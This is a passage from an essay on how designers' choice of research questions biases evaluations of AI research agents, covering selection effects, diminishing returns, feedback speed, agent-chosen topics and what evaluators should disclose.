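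## How the choice of questions shapes what is measured

Designers look for questions that are important, still open and cheap to answer. Researchers look for the same questions when planning their own projects, and they have had more time to find them. A designer who finds one therefore has reason to wonder why nobody has already spent the few hundred dollars needed to answer it.

### Why few cheap open questions are important

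Suppose a field has 1,000 questions, of which 30% are cheap and, independently, 30% are important. Of the 300 cheap questions, 90 are important and 210 are unimportant. Researchers tend to work on important questions first. If they have answered 90% of the cheap important questions and 40% of the cheap unimportant ones, 9 important and 126 unimportant questions remain. The share of important questions among the cheap ones still open has then fallen from 30% to about 7%.

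In general,

important share = p × (1 − a) ÷ (p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × (1 − b)),

where p is the share of questions that are important to begin with, a is the fraction of cheap important questions that researchers have answered, and b is the same fraction for cheap unimportant ones. The result depends heavily on a. With p at 30% and b at 40%, it changes as follows:

| Cheap important questions already answered | Important questions left | All cheap questions left | Important share |
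|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54 | 180 | 30% |
| 60% | 36 | 162 | 22% |
| 80% | 18 | 144 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 135 | 7% |

Statisticians call this a selection effect. Cost and importance were unrelated in the full list of 1,000 questions, and they became related among the open ones only because researchers preferred to answer the important cheap questions. The effect may be much weaker among expensive questions. If researchers could afford to answer only 10% of those, and chose them regardless of importance, 189 of the 630 left open would be important, which is still 30%.

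Experts who try to pick the nine important questions out of the 135 cheap open ones will also pick many unimportant ones. If they judge importance correctly 80% of the time, they would choose about seven of the nine important questions and about 25 of the 126 unimportant ones, so fewer than a quarter of their choices would be important.

The nine may also be unusually hard. Several people have probably tried any important question that costs so little, so if it is still open, it may be because it is hard. An unimportant question can stay open simply because nobody tried it. If an agent does worse on the important questions in a test, they may just be harder, but evaluators could easily mistake the lower score for poor judgment about what matters.

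However, new models and tools keep raising questions that nobody could have asked a year earlier. If 100 new cheap questions appear, 30 of them important, and researchers haven't reached any yet, the pool contains 39 important questions out of 235, or 17%. Other questions are open only because they need weeks of tedious work, such as repeating an existing analysis on 40 more models. Designers can look for both kinds, for example by asking researchers what a recent release has made possible, or what they would study with an extra assistant. They have to act quickly, though, because researchers can now give the tedious questions to their own agents.

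### Easy gains go first

The apple-picking model of AI research leads to a related prediction: an agent quickly makes the easy improvements to a problem, like someone picking the lowest apples, and then gets much less from each further dollar. A newer AI model may be able to make harder improvements, or a person may have an idea that makes more improvements easy. Two agents might therefore achieve less on a problem than two people, even if one agent achieves as much as one person.

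If this is right, an agent's measured ability depends on who has already worked on the problem. The agent may look strong on a training script that only people have tuned, and much weaker on the same script after another agent has spent a week on it. In the public contest to train a small language model in the least time, people cut the training time by 21% in 2024 with an optimizer called Muon. By March 2026, two patches made with AI help had each saved about 1%. Newer agents have done much better in the version of the contest that counts training steps, though mostly with techniques that people had already published.

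Some evidence from inside an AI company seems to conflict with the model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

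Anthropic as a whole can speed up even while any one model runs out of easy gains on an old problem, because the company keeps producing new models and its researchers keep supplying ideas. An evaluation usually tests one model on one problem at a time, where diminishing returns are more likely to appear.

### The likely direction of each bias

| Designers' choice | Questions it favours | Likely effect on how able agents look |
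|---|---|---|
| A small computing budget | Small models, short runs, work that lacked only labour | Better |
| Tasks with quick, clear feedback | Tuning, debugging, speed | Better |
| Removing questions that current agents can answer | Questions on which those agents fail | Worse |
| Questions from the authors of papers | Findings that suit a conference | Unclear |

Agents can do a lot of work at low cost, so they have an advantage on questions that researchers haven't had time to study. When the models are small, a mistake also wastes little compute. With a budget of 200 GPU-hours and runs that take 1.3 GPU-hours each, an agent can make about 150 runs, and a badly chosen one uses less than 1% of the budget. If a run takes 188 GPU-hours, the agent can make only one. Deciding which run is worth making is a large part of research that needs a lot of compute per run, and questions that need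 only small runs hardly test that skill.

Questions from paper authors leave out much of the work at an AI company. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in six categories, including watching training runs for problems and keeping large computing clusters healthy. An agent that did these jobs well would get no credit for them in a shadow evaluation. But conference reviewers expect more novelty than many company projects need, so it is hard to say whether questions from paper authors make agents look more or less useful than they are.

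### Quick feedback and judgment

METR's November 2026 update supports the idea that quick feedback favours agents. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original set, as well as more open-ended ones. On tasks with checkable answers, models kept improving rapidly, as METR had reported before.

The models did less well on tasks that relied on judgment. Besides failing to design a useful evaluation, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. One probable reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. Such training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. A designer who picks questions for quick feedback therefore also picks the kind of work that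 models have been trained on most.

Scoring philosophical arguments is very different from machine learning research, and METR's staff may judge new evaluations strictly. The results suggest that agents are currently weaker at judgment, but they don't show whether agents are improving at it.

The mix of tasks can change an agent's average score even within ordinary engineering. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes figures that OpenAI published about its own work. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but their success rate varied widely by type of task. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. A test with four training-run checks for every inference task would give these agents an average of 68%, while reversing the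 proportions would give 36%.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' benchmark scores to estimate the length of task they could complete 80% of the time, and compared this with OpenAI's and Google's figures for internal tasks. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are one commentator's calculation, and the companies may define tasks and estimate human time differently from METR. Even if the true ratio is only five, a score on tidy tasks would be a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone on messy ones.

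### Questions that agents choose for themselves

Designers can avoid picking specific questions by letting the agent do it. Their preferences may still have a large influence through the instructions, though, as Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, found while developing a system of this kind. In 13 development runs, Fujimura changed the instructions between runs and recorded which questions the agent considered and which one it chose. Four of the runs show the pattern:

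| What the instructions said about the area | Candidate questions | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, with "problems of the AI era" welcome | 9 of 16 about AI or its tools | Silent errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | 16 of 19 about the behaviour of AI models or research practice | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
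| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 11 of 15 about computer systems | How to rank documents in a search |
| No set field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 about societal problems | How to monitor PFAS, a group of chemicals, in drinking water |

Only one or two sentences set the research area in each version. Fujimura describes these as observations, not controlled comparisons, because other parts of the instructions also changed. The model changed too, although the last two runs in the table used the same one. A designer could test the effect properly by running the same agent several times with each version of those sentences and changing nothing else.

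The agent's working conditions may also have influenced its topics. In one run, 7 of its 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication, which are ways of coping with limits like those in its instructions. Fujimura later told the agent not to derive topics from its resource limits. Similarly, the robot control proposals in AlphaIdeaBench moved from simulation to a real robot as the budget grew. An agent choosing a question under a tight budget may therefore pick one about resource limits, and evaluators shouldn't take this as a sign of what it considers important.

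This makes it harder to interpret experiments that give agents more computing power. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents with ResearchArena, a simple scaffold in which the agent receives a research field, comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes a paper. The agents wrote 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, using at most one A6000 graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. All three agents then reviewed every paper, including their own, along with its code and logs, and scored it on a ten-point scale.

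Zhang and colleagues reran the eight fields that need a GPU on faster H100s, using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. The average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They conclude that the bottleneck was the agent's ability to design experiments rather than computing power. Consistent with this, about half of all 117 papers had underpowered experiments, such as ones that used a single small dataset or only one seed.

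The rerun is good evidence that Codex didn't turn faster hardware into better papers. But the agents knew their hardware and time limit when they planned, so they could choose ideas that fit within them. Codex planned only 5.7 experiments per paper on average and often described its work as a pilot study. If designers had set a question that needed 800 GPU-hours, more compute could have made a large difference. Designers therefore can't conclude from this experiment whether they can safely give an agent a small budget for a question they chose themselves.

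In the same study, the ranking of agents could depend heavily on the field. Claude Code and Codex had almost the same average score over all 13 fields, at about 4.6 and 4.5. In probabilistic methods, Claude Code averaged 5.32, which is higher than Codex averaged in any field. In supervised representation learning, which trains models to describe data in a useful form, Codex averaged 4.89 and Claude Code only about 3.8. An evaluation limited to either field would have produced a clear winner, but a different one in each case. Each field average covers only three papers, so some of these differences are surely due to chance, but an evaluation with only three papers per agent would be subject to the same chance variation.

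Designers who select among many agent-written proposals face a related choice, because the most feasible proposals may not be the most significant. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four systems that propose research on 100 topics in language processing. All four used GPT-5.6 Luna, and two other models judged their proposals in pairs. In the team's own system, InsightAgents, several agents read different lines of research and then debate.

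| Criterion | System ranked first |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | AI Scientist-v2, according to both judges |
| Significance | InsightAgents, according to both judges |
| Novelty | InsightAgents, according to both judges |
| Expected effectiveness | InsightAgents, according to both judges |
| Clarity | The judges disagreed |

AI Scientist-v2 came second overall, but a designer who selected for feasibility alone would tend to choose its proposals and give up some significance. When two researchers ranked the proposals on ten of the topics, AI Scientist-v2 was only slightly ahead on feasibility, while InsightAgents led by more on significance. The two researchers agreed in only 44% of comparisons, counting shared ties, and nobody carried out the research. The results suggest that designers should score feasibility and significance separately and use feasibility as a minimum requirement, because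 a question that already fits the budget does not become a better test by using less of it.

### Two hand-picked questions

Kirgis and colleagues chose two papers for their shadow evaluations that matched their idea of an empirical NeurIPS paper, and they discuss how this choice could have affected the results. Other researchers might have picked less open-ended questions, and agents might do better on incremental ones that need less creativity. The agents' work was rejected on both questions, which could mean that agents fail at nearly all open-ended research, or that they fail at the ambitious kind and do well at the rest.

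Some of the core team are also known for the view that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into runaway superintelligence any time soon. Someone with this view might unintentionally prefer questions on which agents are likely to fail, just as someone who expects rapid self-improvement might prefer questions that suit agents. Kirgis and colleagues tried to counter their own leanings with generous budgets, several trial runs and coauthors who held different views. They also surveyed their coauthors, but the respondents didn't see the questions, so they couldn't judge whether the questions were fair.

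Their best suggestion is for people with different expectations to run such evaluations, both within a team and across teams. When choosing questions, a researcher who expects agents to succeed and one who expects them to fail could each nominate ten and strike out three of the other's. The agents would then attempt the remaining 14. If they did equally badly on both people's questions, it would be much harder to blame the result on the team's views.

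Open questions may also be the wrong test if AI progress depends mostly on well-specified optimization. Kirgis and colleagues accept that it might.

This argument has some support. Most of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected AI research to speed up significantly once models could solve the engineering evaluations of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes something close to that. By September 2026, the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI believes such tools are meaningfully speeding up its research, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

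At OpenAI, however, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company's experience is therefore evidence about agents that work on questions chosen by good researchers, but it can't show what would happen without those researchers.

The right mix of questions depends on which forecast the designers want to test. Designers who want to know whether agents help researchers work twice as fast should sample the tasks that researchers hand over to agents, most of which are probably well specified. Testing whether agents could replace the researchers requires open questions, including expensive ones where a bad decision wastes most of the budget. Agents could score low on open questions and still greatly speed up delegated tasks, but that speed-up wouldn't show that the open questions were unimportant.

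### What designers should disclose

Readers can correct for some of these biases if they know how the designers arrived at their questions. A short table of how many questions each filter removed would go a long way. Here is an invented example:

| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Collected 250 from surveys and lists, 100 from workshop calls and 50 from researchers | | 400 |
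| Removed those needing more than 200 GPU-hours | 220 | 180 |
| Removed those with a published answer | 70 | 110 |
| Removed those with a trivial answer | 45 | 65 |
| Removed those that a named current agent answered well | 25 | 40 |
| Drew 20 at random for the test | 20 | 20 |

Suppose the agent used as a filter then takes the test and answers 5 of the 20 questions, or 25%. A reader needs the table to estimate from this score how many of the 65 usable questions the agent can answer. It would probably answer about 10 of the 40 that passed the filter. It had already answered the 25 that the designers removed, so it can answer roughly 35 of the 65, or 54%.

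The table also shows that designers rejected over half of the candidates for cost, but not whether those were the important ones. Designers can check this by mixing the 20 test questions with 40 of those rejected for cost and asking a few experts to rate the importance of all 60, without telling them which are which. If the experts rate 30% of the expensive questions as important but only 5% of the test questions, the test is weak evidence of how well agents do important research. Samples this small would reveal only a large difference, but each expert would need just a few hours.

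For each source of questions, designers should say who supplied them and how those people are connected to the team. They should also state the team's own expectations, as Kirgis and colleagues did. If the agent chose its own question, readers need the exact instructions, since a single sentence in them may have steered the agent towards a topic. Fujimura published the instructions, along with the candidate questions the agent rejected and its reasons.

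Designers should describe the budget just as precisely, including the type and number of processors, the hours, the model credit and any human help. Zhang and colleagues list their faster hardware as one H100 in one place and eight in another, so a reader can't tell how much extra computing Codex had. Designers should also report how much of the budget each agent used. They should say which questions they would have asked with ten times as much money, so readers can see which kinds of research the test left out.

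Epoch AI warns against "streetlighting", or drawing conclusions from whatever is easiest to measure, and its task list is a convenient way to describe what else is missing. Designers could mark which of the sixty or so tasks their questions exercise, so that readers can see, for instance, that a test covers running experiments but not deciding which results to scale up. The list is a first attempt based on how people work now, and future AI systems may do research differently.

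Designers have to keep some questions private so that they can reuse them. They can still publish the number of questions removed at each step, the rules they applied and the budget without revealing the questions. They can usually also publish the full text of rejected questions that they will never use, unless the researchers who supplied those questions object.
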